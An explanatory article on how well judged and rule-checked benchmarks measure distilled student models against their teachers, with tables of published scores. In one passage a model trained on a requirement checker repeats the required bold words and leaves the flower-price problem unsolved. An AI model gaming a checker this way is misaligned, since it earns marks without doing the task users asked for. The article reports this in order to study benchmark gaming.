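The case for judged benchmarks is that they test open-ended answers cheaply and rank models much as people do. Li and colleagues compared three of these benchmarks with Chatbot Arena on the same 20 models.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, first version | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with separate confidence intervals | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% | 85.8% |
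| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | n/a |
| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $20 | very high |

For a developer choosing among dozens of models, this is impressive value. However, MT-Bench has nearly the same correlation as the other two benchmarks, even though it can hardly tell most pairs apart. Rank correlation rewards a benchmark for putting the models in roughly the right order. The usual formula is

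$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models correctly except that it puts a student just above its teacher when people put it just below. Each model is off by one rank, so the sum of the squared differences is 2 and the correlation is 0.998. If the benchmark reversed all ten neighbouring pairs (first with second, third with fourth and so on), the correlation would still be 0.985. With style control on both sides, Arena-Hard's actual correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.986.

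Because of this weakness, Li and colleagues also measured how many pairs of models each benchmark could separate. When style-controlled Arena-Hard separated two models, its ranking nearly always matched Chatbot Arena's, which is good evidence for using it to find large differences. But it left about one pair in eight unseparated, and a teacher and a student that matches it would be one of those pairs.

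The correlation also depends on which models are in the comparison. Dubois and colleagues reported 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval with 38 models, whereas Li and colleagues found 0.92 with 20 and *Auto-Arena* (2024) found 0.82 with nine. Separability varies too. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports 80% for Arena-Hard and 73.3% for AlpacaEval, both lower than in the table above.

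On individual prompts, agreement with people is much weaker. Klu reproduces an early AlpacaEval test on about 650 instructions, each with four human votes. The GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time, and an individual person did 65.7% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched the majority 62.2% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of prompts can produce a sound ranking from noisy judgments, but it doesn't remove a preference the judge applies on every prompt.

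### How a student can score too well

A benchmark overstates a student's general ability when its prompts resemble the student's training data. Instruction benchmarks are especially prone to this because their requirements follow templates. Pyatkin and colleagues cite a technical report for Nemotron-4 340B, a large Nvidia model, that describes making training examples from IFEval's own types of requirement. A student trained on a teacher's answers to thousands of prompts with those requirements may do well on IFEval without being able to follow unfamiliar instructions.

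Searching for copied text can miss training instructions that closely resemble a benchmark's. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) reports finding no runs of words shared by its training data and IFEval's test prompts, and concludes that contamination was not a concern. But the instructions "use no more than six sentences" and "limit your reply to nine sentences" train nearly the same skill while sharing few words.

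Pyatkin and colleagues cite the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores as evidence of overfitting, but this evidence is ambiguous because they also chose IFBench's requirements to be difficult. Their experiment with the numbers inside the requirements is a better test. In one condition, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and be tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the test range. The types of requirement stayed the same, so IFBench's harder tasks can't explain the difference.

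A developer can also tune a student to the scoring method. Pyatkin and colleagues did this openly, rewarding models whenever a program found that they had met a requirement. The table gives the scores of Tülu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model, before and after this training, and after a variant that also rewarded generally good answers. (AlpacaEval was evidently still in use in July 2025.)

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
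|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After training on requirements | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| With an added reward for general quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The trained model got better at meeting requirements, including some it hadn't practised, but its ordinary answers got worse. In one extreme example, a model had to solve a problem about flower prices while using certain words and putting some text in bold. It repeated the required words in bold and did not solve the problem. A program that checks only the requirements can give such an answer full marks.

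Tuning to a judge is harder to prove, because a model that gives better answers should also win more often. Still, Li and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 70B's Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5 just by asking the model for more detail, an advantage that disappeared under style control. When Dubois and colleagues added length control to AlpacaEval, the models that lost the most places were preference-tuned open models. The researchers interpreted this as consistent with earlier models having exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

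Some results still look suspicious after length control. Klu's December 2024 list gives a version of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 a length-controlled score of 76.7%, while GPT-4o, a much more capable general model, scored 57.5% in a July 2024 list. Klu cautions against reading differences between the two lists as gains, and the Gemma result was a community submission. Even so, it seems more likely that tuning fitted the small model to GPT-4 Turbo's preferences than that the small model overtook GPT-4o in general. Answers with no useful content have also scored highly on judged benchmarks.

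Ratings based on human votes can also be inflated. Some companies have privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, purely by chance.

Easy prompts can make a student look close to its teacher without any tuning. Suppose the judge prefers the student's answer on 30% of hard prompts and on 50% of easy ones, where the two models are equally good. If 90% of the benchmark is easy, the student's overall win rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 48%, only two points below parity despite its large weakness on hard prompts.

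Li and colleagues found this pattern when they grouped prompts by how many of the seven qualities each had and compared pairs such as GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The stronger model's lead generally grew with the number of qualities. They also built one benchmark from the best prompts in WildChat, a set of real ChatGPT conversations, and another from 250 WildChat prompts chosen at random. The selected prompts separated 86.7% of model pairs and had a rank correlation of 0.92 with human votes, compared with 75.6% and 0.46 for the random prompts. The selection favours technical problems, though, so a student that fails on database queries but handles everyday emails well may look worse on Arena-Hard than it does to its users.

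### Which benchmark supports which claim?

For a new student model in 2026, a reasonable choice is to have a judge model compare its answers directly with the teacher's on the prompts from Arena-Hard's second version, using a judge whose weights the developer can keep. IFBench can test instruction following separately if its requirements weren't in the training data. IFEval is still worth running to check for basic failures, since a low score on such an easy test would be informative. Public votes are worth adding if both models can receive them over the same period.

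| Test | Claim it can support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Judged chat set with a shared baseline | The judge prefers each model to the baseline about equally often | Which model it would prefer side by side |
| Judged chat set comparing student and teacher directly | The judge prefers each model's answers about equally often | Whether people would agree, and whether the facts are right |
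| IFEval | The student meets 25 familiar types of requirement about as reliably as its teacher | Unfamiliar requirements and the quality of the answer |
| IFBench, single-turn | The student meets less familiar requirements about as reliably | Requirements that a program can't check |
| IFBench, multi-turn | The student revises an answer to fit a new requirement about as reliably | Longer conversations, and whether the revision is still a good answer |
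| Public votes on Arena | Visitors like the two models about equally well on their own prompts | Errors that visitors can't spot, and specialist uses |

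## How close do students come to their teachers in published results?

In October 2023, Zephyr-7B scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, while Llama-2-Chat-70B, a model ten times its size, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr's win rate was slightly lower, at 90.60% against 92.66%. Tunstall and colleagues called this performance competitive, which was fair on those numbers. In the same results, Zephyr scored below both of its teachers on MT-Bench. GPT-4, which rated its preference data, scored 8.99, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote its first training conversations, scored 7.94.

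Zephyr's score is partly due to its base model. Mistral's own chat model, built from the same seven-billion-parameter base, scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, level with Llama-2-Chat-70B, without any of Zephyr's training. Zephyr was also weaker in some subjects than its average suggests. Tunstall and colleagues found it much worse than proprietary models on MT-Bench's maths and coding questions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it scored 61.44 to Llama-2-Chat-70B's 69.83.

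On AlpacaEval, Zephyr appeared to beat one of its teachers, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about one point. GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate was 89.37%. But the baseline, text-davinci-003, was so weak that good models had little room to differ. Eight of the ten models with AlpacaEval scores in the comparison, including GPT-4, fell between 87% and 96%. AlpacaEval 2.0 later replaced the baseline with GPT-4 Turbo. On that version, Zephyr's raw win rate was 11.0%, compared with 14.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With length control, Zephyr scored 13.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22.7%. The baseline may not explain the whole reversal, because the judge also changed and the two tests may have used different versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

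### One student, five scores

Gu and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they compared each student with its own teacher. Gemma-2-9B taught Gemma-2-2B, and Llama-3.1-8B taught Llama-3.2-3B. Each student generated four answers to each of about 60,000 prompts and learned its teacher's preferences among them.

Llama-3.1-70B judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, and GPT-4 Turbo judged those on MT-Bench. The fourth test, GSM8K, needs no judge because its roughly 1,300 school maths problems have definite answers.

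These benchmarks use different scales, so it helps to calculate how much of the original gap the training closed. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, use this measure for models trained on maths and coding:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{student after training} - \text{student before training}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before training}}.$$

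Applying it to the scores that Gu and colleagues reported gives the "gap closed" rows below.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (teacher) | 42.50 | 55.27 | 61.16 | 6.99 | 87.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B before | 41.99 | 39.51 | 37.55 | 6.70 | 51.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B after | 59.50 | 49.62 | 60.00 | 7.02 | 59.29 |
| Gap closed | almost no gap to close | 64% | 95% | 110% | 21% |
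| Llama-3.1-8B (teacher) | 38.93 | 37.01 | 52.66 | 7.00 | 84.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before | 29.02 | 27.82 | 31.70 | 6.42 | 57.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B after | 32.55 | 33.61 | 46.73 | 6.84 | 62.24 |
| Gap closed | 36% | 63% | 72% | 72% | 19% |

The Gemma rows vary so much by benchmark that a developer could report almost any result by choosing among them. The student beats its teacher by 17 points on raw win rate but trails it by nearly six once length is controlled. It is about one point behind on Arena-Hard and 0.03 ahead on MT-Bench. On GSM8K it gets 28 more problems wrong out of every 100. The paper's abstract says that the student surpasses its teacher on MT-Bench, but the 0.03 lead comes to about five marks in total over 160 replies and may be noise.

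The raw win rate is the least informative column. By this measure, the two-billion-parameter student nearly matched its nine-billion-parameter teacher before any distillation, scoring 41.99% to the teacher's 42.50%. Length control raises the teacher's score by 13 points and lowers the trained student's by 10, leaving a gap of almost 16 points. This suggests that the teacher's answers were shorter than the baseline's and that the student's had become longer. The Arena-Hard scores are not length-controlled either, so length may also have contributed to the near-tie there.

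The raw score is also suspiciously high. A win rate of 59.50% means the judge preferred Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, to the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, on about six prompts in ten, and it's hard to believe that Gemma-2-2B had become the better assistant.

The Llama student got closer to its teacher on every benchmark but didn't reach it on any. The two students closed almost the same share of the gap on length-controlled AlpacaEval (64% and 63%) and on GSM8K (21% and 19%). The two pairs differ greatly in the other three columns. With only two pairs, the agreement could be a coincidence, but it is some reason to trust the length-controlled AlpacaEval and GSM8K columns more.

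Other training methods produced the same pattern in the Gemma student. Training on the teacher's written answers closed 73% of the gap on Arena-Hard, 22% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 11% on GSM8K. Matching token probabilities on stored answers closed 63%, 14% and 8%. Gu and colleagues' method did better than both on every benchmark, but all three methods closed much more of the gap on Arena-Hard than on GSM8K. This may be because a student picks up its teacher's way of answering more easily than its teacher's ability to solve problems.

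Some of the method's advantage may come from tuning. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the teacher's multiple-choice picks count relative to its probabilities. Gu and colleagues tried several values, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval score peaked at 0.8, the value they used in their main experiments. If they chose it for that reason, they tuned the method slightly to the benchmark. The choice matters because without the multiple-choice question, the Gemma student reached only 41.59%, about two points above its starting score.

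The Arena-Hard score also differs slightly between the main results (60.00) and an appendix (59.50), for what appears to be the same model. This half-point difference matters here because it is nearly half of the gap between the student and its teacher.

### What changes with a different teacher?

Gu and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-2B with a larger teacher, Gemma-2-27B.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
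|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B taught by the 9B model | 49.62 | 60.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B taught by the 27B model | 55.96 | 69.90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.27 | 61.16 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 56.89 | 76.09 |

The student taught by the 27B model beats Gemma-2-9B on both benchmarks. Gemma-2-9B is four times the student's size but wasn't its teacher. The student trails its teacher by about one point on AlpacaEval and six on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval gap is less impressive than it looks, because a student that catches the 9B model will appear close to the 27B model too. The two models are less than two points apart on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 15 on Arena-Hard.

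A student can gain more from a teacher in a different model family than from one in its own. Llama-3.2-3B scored 33.61% on length-controlled AlpacaEval with Llama-3.1-8B as its teacher and 51.96% with Gemma-2-9B. With the Gemma teacher, it scored 15 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B and about three points lower than Gemma-2-9B. However, the judge was another Llama model, and judge models can give higher scores to models from their own family.

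A student can remain far behind even a good teacher. Gemma-2-9B was also the teacher for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a smaller model from Alibaba. The student's win rate more than doubled, from 9.37% to 20.57%, but was still 35 points below its teacher's.

### Comparing students directly with their teachers

Most of these results compare both models with a common baseline, but *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) allows direct comparisons. To avoid putting very small models at a disadvantage on AlpacaEval, the researchers used answers from their own distilled student as the baseline. The teacher's score is therefore its win rate against that student, and subtracting it from 100 gives the student's win rate against its teacher.

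ADPA uses two copies of the teacher, one from before preference tuning and one from after. The student writes an answer, and training rewards it for favouring the tokens that preference tuning made more likely in the teacher. For example, if tuning raised the teacher's probability for a word from 0.2 to 0.4, the student learns to use that word more often in the same position. If tuning left the probability unchanged, the student gets no reward for using the word, however common it is.

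Gao and colleagues tested four pairs of models on two preference datasets, DPO-MIX-7K and HelpSteer2. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge throughout. The MT-Bench scores below are for DPO-MIX-7K.

| Student | Teacher | Student's win rate, DPO-MIX-7K | Student's win rate, HelpSteer2 | MT-Bench, student and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M | Mistral-7B | 14.8% | 6.1% | 2.56 and 5.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3% | 9.7% | 3.88 and 6.26 |
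| Danube2-1.8B | Mistral-7B | 38.9% | 17.5% | 4.12 and 5.64 |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | 57.4% | 28.7% | 4.53 and 5.65 |

Students do better when they are closer in size to their teachers, and the order is the same on both datasets. Danube3-500M has about one fourteenth of its teacher's parameters, and Llama-2-7B has about half. The pairs also differ in age and design, so size may not be the only cause.

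Only one student, Llama-2-7B, beat its teacher, and the result depended on the training data. It won by 57.4% to 42.6% when both models had trained on DPO-MIX-7K, but lost by 28.7% to 71.3% when both had trained on HelpSteer2. Even with DPO-MIX-7K, it scored more than a point below its teacher on MT-Bench. The two benchmarks use different questions, and Gao and colleagues report win rates without adjusting for answer length, so longer answers could account for some of the disagreement.

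An extended version, ADPA+, first trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities on both preferred and rejected answers. It raised all four students' MT-Bench scores, but again none scored as high as its teacher. On DPO-MIX-7K, Danube2-1.8B scored 4.40 to its teacher's 5.64. Yet the student and its seven-billion-parameter teacher had almost identical AlpacaEval win rates against the ADPA baseline, 61.0% and 61.1%, which on their own would suggest that the student had matched its teacher.

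ADPA+ raised Llama-3.2-1B's MT-Bench score from 3.29 to 4.02, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, fell from 6.82% to 5.16%. Its teacher scored 48.01% on GSM8K.

### A student as large as its teacher

Distillation can change a model's internal design as well as its size. Mamba-Zephyr has seven billion parameters, the same as its teacher, Zephyr-7B, but fewer attention layers. These layers let each new token draw directly on a long window of earlier ones, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Mamba-Zephyr's developers replaced half of them with Mamba layers, which pass along a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens. They copied the remaining parts from Zephyr and trained the hybrid on Zephyr's answers.

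| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B (teacher) | 7.34 | 10.99 | 13.20 |
| Mamba-Zephyr (student) | 7.31 | 16.69 | 20.66 |
| Llama-3-8B (teacher) | 8.00 | 22.60 | 22.90 |
| Mamba-Llama3 (student) | 7.35 | 26.69 | 29.61 |

Both hybrids beat their teachers on AlpacaEval, but neither did on MT-Bench. Another version of Mamba-Llama3 with three quarters of the attention layers replaced still beat its teacher on length-controlled AlpacaEval, with 25.85%, but dropped to 6.86 on MT-Bench.

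Besides training the hybrids on the teachers' answers, the developers fine-tuned them on three public sets of instructions and then on preference pairs. This extra training is a more likely cause of the AlpacaEval lead than the Mamba layers, which the developers added to make them faster.

The same problem affects comparisons in which the student is smaller. Google had already tuned both Gemma-2 models for chat, but Gu and colleagues gave only the 2B student, not the 9B teacher, another round of preference training. If that round would have improved the teacher's score too, some of the student's apparent catching up is due to the teacher not getting it. Gao and colleagues avoided this by tuning each teacher on the same preference data as its student, which may be one reason their students trail by more.

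### Scores from the developers of current models

Large developers now use distillation to produce families of small models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six distilled models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters. They first learned from their teachers' written answers and then went through on-policy distillation, in which the teacher was either Qwen3-32B or the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B.

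The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a later model family that also handles images, compares several small Qwen models on IFEval and the second version of Arena-Hard. In thinking mode, the models write out their reasoning before they answer.

| | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2 | IFEval, thinking | Arena-Hard v2, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.1 | 4.1 | 72.5 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.2 | 9.5 | 81.9 | 13.7 |
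| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 15.5 | 85.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, July 2025 revision | 83.4 | 43.4 | 87.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.7 | 46.3 | 83.2 | 51.1 |

With thinking turned off, the last four models are within 2.5 points of one another on IFEval but almost 37 points apart on Arena-Hard. Judged by IFEval alone, the original Qwen3-4B would seem to match any of the others. The July 2025 revision has the same number of parameters as the original but scores more than four times as high on Arena-Hard, so later changes in training made a much bigger difference than doubling the size to eight billion parameters did.

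The published results compare these models with other small models rather than with their teachers, so a reader has to find a teacher's score elsewhere. If another source gave the teacher 45 on the same version of Arena-Hard, the revised four-billion-parameter model would look like a match at 43.4, but the two sources might have used different judges or thinking modes. A proper comparison would run both models under the same conditions.

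The next table lists the score gaps between students and their actual teachers. A positive number means the student scored higher, and a dash means GSM8K scores are not available for both models. The AlpacaEval gaps are length-controlled, and the two students from Gao and colleagues are the ADPA+ versions trained on DPO-MIX-7K.

| Student | Teacher | Judged benchmark | Judge | Gap | GSM8K gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
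| Zephyr-7B | GPT-4 | MT-Bench | GPT-4 | −1.65 | – |
| Zephyr-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo | −9.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama-3.1-70B | −5.7 | −28.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-27B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama-3.1-70B | −0.9 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama-3.1-70B | −3.4 | −21.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama-3.1-70B | −3.3 | – |
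| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | GPT-4 Turbo | −2.24 | −42.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | MT-Bench | GPT-4 Turbo | −0.57 | – |
| Mamba-Zephyr | Zephyr-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo | +7.5 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B | Arena-Hard v2 | GPT-4.1 recommended | teacher's score missing | – |

Some developers distil earlier, during pretraining, which makes the chat scores of finished models harder to interpret. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes small models that Mistral made from a larger one, Mistral Small 3.1. Mistral removed parts of the large model, trained the remaining model to imitate the original, and repeated the process to get smaller sizes, using the original as the teacher at every stage. The chat models then went through further training, so a comparison with Mistral Small's chat version would measure that training as well as the distillation.

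Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, which Nvidia made by a similar method, gives some idea of how much ability a model can lose through pruning. Nvidia removed half of Llama 3.1 8B's layers and trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens with the full model as teacher. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that the result kept 49.2% of the original's GSM8K score and 34.3% of its score on MBPP+, a coding test. These scores are for the released model straight after distillation. Nvidia reported stronger results after instruction and preference tuning, so some of the lost ability may have been recoverable.

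### On-policy distillation in 2026

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own mistakes, so it might close more of the gap. Recent research has mostly tested this on maths and code, where answers are easy to check. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), for example, uses Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher for the 1.7B and 4B models and tests them mainly on maths.

Zhao and colleagues ran on-policy distillation on seven student-teacher pairs, for 200 updates each. In the five pairs where the teacher was larger, the student closed between 13.0% and 47.5% of the accuracy gap. Distillation from Qwen3-14B improved Qwen3-4B's coding score by only 0.75 points. The student's token probabilities stopped getting closer to the teacher's early in training, even though the two still differed substantially.

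In the other two pairs, the teacher was a copy of the student trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. These students closed 77.4% and 70.7% of the gap. A teacher of the same size and origin was evidently much easier to imitate, though Zhao and colleagues say their measurements don't establish why.

Two hundred updates may be too few to judge the method, although the plateaus suggest that more updates alone wouldn't have helped much. In the two cases where Zhao and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's written answers before on-policy distillation, the extra stage didn't help. One student reached 40.2% with it and 42.7% without it, and the other reached 22.6% with it and 22.7% without it. The Qwen3 students had also been through distillation at Alibaba before these experiments, so they may already have learned most of what a larger Qwen model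 could easily teach them.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies instruction following on IFEval, with the July 2025 revision of Qwen3-4B as teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as student. In the Qwen3-VL report, the teacher scores 83.4 on IFEval without thinking and the student scores 67.1. The experiment looks for the source of this gap by replacing some of the student's tokens with the teacher's top choices as the student writes, at positions selected either at random or by how much the two models disagree. Each setting covers all 541 prompts with four answers per prompt, scored with the strict check. If a few replacements fixed most failures, the teacher's advantage would lie in a small number of token choices, which a student might learn more easily than a general improvement in its writing.

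A student can also outperform a much larger teacher on a narrow task. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed its eight-billion-parameter teacher on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The teacher solved 64.5% of the puzzles on the first attempt. When the student was trained with ordinary on-policy distillation instead, its performance collapsed partway through training and finished below the teacher's. The teacher was taken from step 105 of its own reinforcement learning on the puzzles, so it may not have been at its best.

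## Do students learn the teacher's competence or its style?

Gu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 student scored within about a point of its teacher on Arena-Hard but solved 28 fewer of every 100 maths problems. Perhaps it had learned to write like its teacher but not to solve problems as well. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this explanation on an earlier generation of students in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained small models to imitate ChatGPT, then compared how much people liked the models' answers with how often the answers were right.

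At the time, several open models trained on ChatGPT's answers seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. If they were right, a company selling access to a chatbot was also giving its competitors a cheap way to copy it.

### The 2023 imitation experiment

Gudibande and colleagues trained three base models to copy ChatGPT's written answers: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The answers came mostly from conversations that users had posted online. The full collection had about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

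About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts held out from training. They rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Because that figure includes ties, the win rate with ties counted as half could be anywhere from 35% (if all of those answers were ties) to 70% (if none were). GPT-4, used as a judge, showed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more than the workers did.

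The imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on three tests with checkable answers: MMLU, the programming test HumanEval, and Natural Questions, which covers short facts about Wikipedia subjects. Training on more imitation data brought little improvement on any of them.

| Natural Questions score | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 17 | 20 |
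| After training on broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| After training on similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 31 |

Meanwhile, the imitators' style became very close to ChatGPT's. Before training, LLaMA used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it used one in 81% of them, close to the 83% for ChatGPT when it answered a second time. The share of answers that GPT-4 rated as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's share.

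One example shows how a rater could miss the difference. Both models were asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE adjusts a model's behaviour using the rewards it receives, which vary a lot between attempts. Actor-critic methods make learning steadier by adding a critic, a second component that estimates how good a situation is. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct. The imitator's answer had the same layout, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a summary, but it claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when in fact it has none. Gudibande and colleagues judged the imitator's answer completely inaccurate, but a crowd worker who hadn't studied the subject would have had little reason to doubt it.

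The human comparison also left out coding prompts, because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. This was sensible, but it removed some of the prompts where an imitation model was most likely to fail visibly.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. The researchers showed ChatGPT a few factual questions with answers, asked it for more like them, and trained LLaMA on 6,000 of the results. This closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT on Natural Questions for the 7B model and 64% for the 13B model. Some of that gain may have come from the format of the training answers, which were just a few words long. Natural Questions is scored by exact match, so a model trained on long conversations could lose points for wordiness even when its answer was correct. This test therefore doesn't fully separate knowledge from style either.

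Using a larger base model improved both the checkable test scores and the ratings more than adding imitation data did. Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, which uses perhaps a thousand times as much text as their imitation set, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. Training it on answers it has no basis for knowing may teach it to guess. They concluded that developers of open models should build better base models instead of copying ChatGPT.

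### Replies to the 2023 study

Most of the training conversations gave ChatGPT's conclusions with little of the work behind them. Developers later trained students on reasoning traces, which record a model's attempts, checks and corrections before it answers. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) fine-tuned three models on about 18,000 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Llama 3.2 3B gained over 31 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The dataset had about a fifth as many examples as the 2023 collection, so the number of examples can't explain the difference in results.

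Lippmann and Yang also tested whether students needed traces from a reasoning model. They asked GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to imitate the style by adding phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check" wherever the reasoning changed direction. Students trained on these imitations did nearly as well as students trained on real traces, and in some cases equally well. Even training on traces altered to reach a wrong answer substantially improved the original model. *Shape of Thought* reports a similar gain from traces whose final answers were all wrong.

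Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns. These patterns differ from a list or a confident tone, which doesn't make an answer more correct, because a model that writes "let me check" may go on to check. Since the model works through problems by writing, this habit is arguably part of its competence. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a distilled model used this kind of language much more often than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and suggests that the distilled model was exploring alternatives more actively.

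Six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 show both real gains and superficial imitation. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same family and size on arithmetic, logic and commonsense questions. R1 averaged 97.2%.

| Student | Ordinary model | Distilled model | Gap to R1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
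| Qwen 1.5B | 69.3% | 77.7% | 30% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.3% | 89.2% | 50% |
| Llama 8B | 81.9% | 86.6% | 31% |
| Qwen 14B | 92.2% | 94.6% | 48% |
| Qwen 32B | 94.0% | 95.5% | 47% |
| Llama 70B | 95.3% | 96.4% | 58% |

All six distilled models were more accurate than their counterparts. The biggest average gain was on syllogisms, from 83.9% to 96.4%, while commonsense judgments rose only from 64.8% to 67.1%. Hu and colleagues also compared how much the models wrote on each problem with how long people took on it. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the ordinary models and 0.34 for the distilled models. The students had learned to write at length, but not which problems needed it. People's reaction times don't measure competence, though, and different problems may be hard for a small model.

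Another reply is that 150 million tokens was too little data. Nvidia used over 600 times as much text to distil Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B. This extends the 2023 argument more than it refutes it, because Gudibande and colleagues had said that broad imitation might work with a dataset closer in size to a pretraining set. They also recommended improving base models, which have become much better since LLaMA. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the students whose ordinary counterparts were strongest also scored highest after distillation.

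These changes came together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A 2025 student trained on long reasoning traces usually also started from a base model trained on far more mathematics than LLaMA. Gudibande and colleagues also trained their students only on finished answers, and acknowledged that other ways of using the teacher might do better. On-policy distillation is now the most prominent of these. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use it.

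### How far can on-policy distillation raise a student?

In Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, ordinary on-policy distillation from an eight-billion-parameter teacher raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across seven maths benchmarks from 21.77% to 40.68%. The student had no earlier chat training, so part of the gain may have come from learning to present an answer properly.

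*Solving Without Stopping* (September 2026) measured how the gains depend on the student's size. The teacher was Qwen3-8B and the students were Qwen3 models with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model 32 or 48 times on every problem from two maths competitions and a sample of GSM8K to measure its average accuracy on a single attempt and the share of problems it solved at least once.

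| Student | Before: one attempt | Before: at least one success | After: one attempt | Share of teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no thinking | 42.7% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 92% |
| 1.7B, no thinking | 29.4% | 64.6% | 44.0% | 74% |
| 0.6B, no thinking | 4.8% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 55% |
| 4B, thinking | 53.2% | 76.8% | 65.1% | 76% |
| 1.7B, thinking | 35.8% | 66.4% | 39.2% | 46% |
| 0.6B, thinking | 23.8% | 59.1% | 29.4% | 34% |

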